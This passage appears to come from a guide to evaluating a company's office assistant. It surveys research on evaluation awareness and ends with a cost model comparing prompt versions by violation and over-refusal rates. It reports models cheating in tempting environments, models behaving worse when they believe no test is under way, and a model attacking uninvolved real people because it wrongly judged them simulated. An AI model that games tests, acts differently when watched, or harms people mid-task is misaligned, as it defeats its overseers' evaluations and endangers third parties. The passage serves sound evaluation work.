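A model can notice that it is being tested without acting on it. cheema (2026) makes this distinction about Anthropic's own audit of the same model in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, signals from inside the model linked its belief that it was being tested to a specific choice. But cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

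One way to measure how test awareness affects a model's behavior is to tell the model that it is in a test. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, it cheated in 7% of runs. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

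By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models tested did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved performance in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line said that the benchmark measured behavior, which hints at its purpose.

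The company can try this with the office assistant by adding a line that says the session tests whether it keeps customer records inside the company. If violations fall sharply, the assistant can do better than it normally does, and the rate without the line is closer to what the company should expect. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the assistant may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or it may have already recognized the test without the line.

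More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that builds tests from real conversations with a recently deployed model, after removing identifying details. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't get such conversations because they are private. A company testing its own assistant, however, can take the history of a real working day, replace the customers with made-up ones and change only the last request.

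During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A clean record deserves less weight if the model suspected a test. The incident is also a reason to have the test harness intercept every outgoing message, so that a violation during the test can't reach anyone.

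### Choosing a version

The test gives rates, and the company has to supply the costs. The longer text is worth using if the violations it prevents would cost more than the extra over-refusals and tokens:

$$\Delta_v N_v C_v > \Delta_r N_r C_r + T.$$

Here $\Delta_v$ is the reduction in the violation rate and $\Delta_r$ is the increase in the over-refusal rate. $N_v$ and $N_r$ are the numbers of prohibited and permitted requests in a year, $C_v$ and $C_r$ are the costs of one violation and one over-refusal, and $T$ is the cost of the extra tokens.

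Suppose the office assistant gets 200 prohibited requests a year and 2,000 permitted ones like those in the test. Going by the best estimates, the longer text would prevent 4 violations and cause 120 more over-refusals. Ignoring the extra tokens, the longer text is worth using if a violation does more than 30 times as much harm as an over-refusal.

If a leak costs $20,000 on average and an over-refusal wastes $20 of an employee's time, the longer text saves $80,000 in leaks and costs $2,400 in over-refusals. At 25,000 model calls a year and an assumed $3 per million tokens, its extra 2,850 tokens per call add about $210. The longer text is the better choice here even though the test didn't establish its benefit, because it has a good chance of preventing several leaks and would lose the company only about $2,600 a year if it prevented no violations. More trials would still be worthwhile,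 because the interval includes the possibility that the longer text is slightly worse.

The 150-token text becomes the better choice if software catches most of the violations. At $20,000 per leak, the four violations a year that remain with the longer text would cost $80,000, which could justify holding outside emails for approval. If the hold stops 99% of attempted leaks, the average cost of an attempt falls from $20,000 to $200. The longer text then saves $800 a year in leaks but still costs $2,600 in over-refusals and tokens, so the company should use the hold with the 150-token text.
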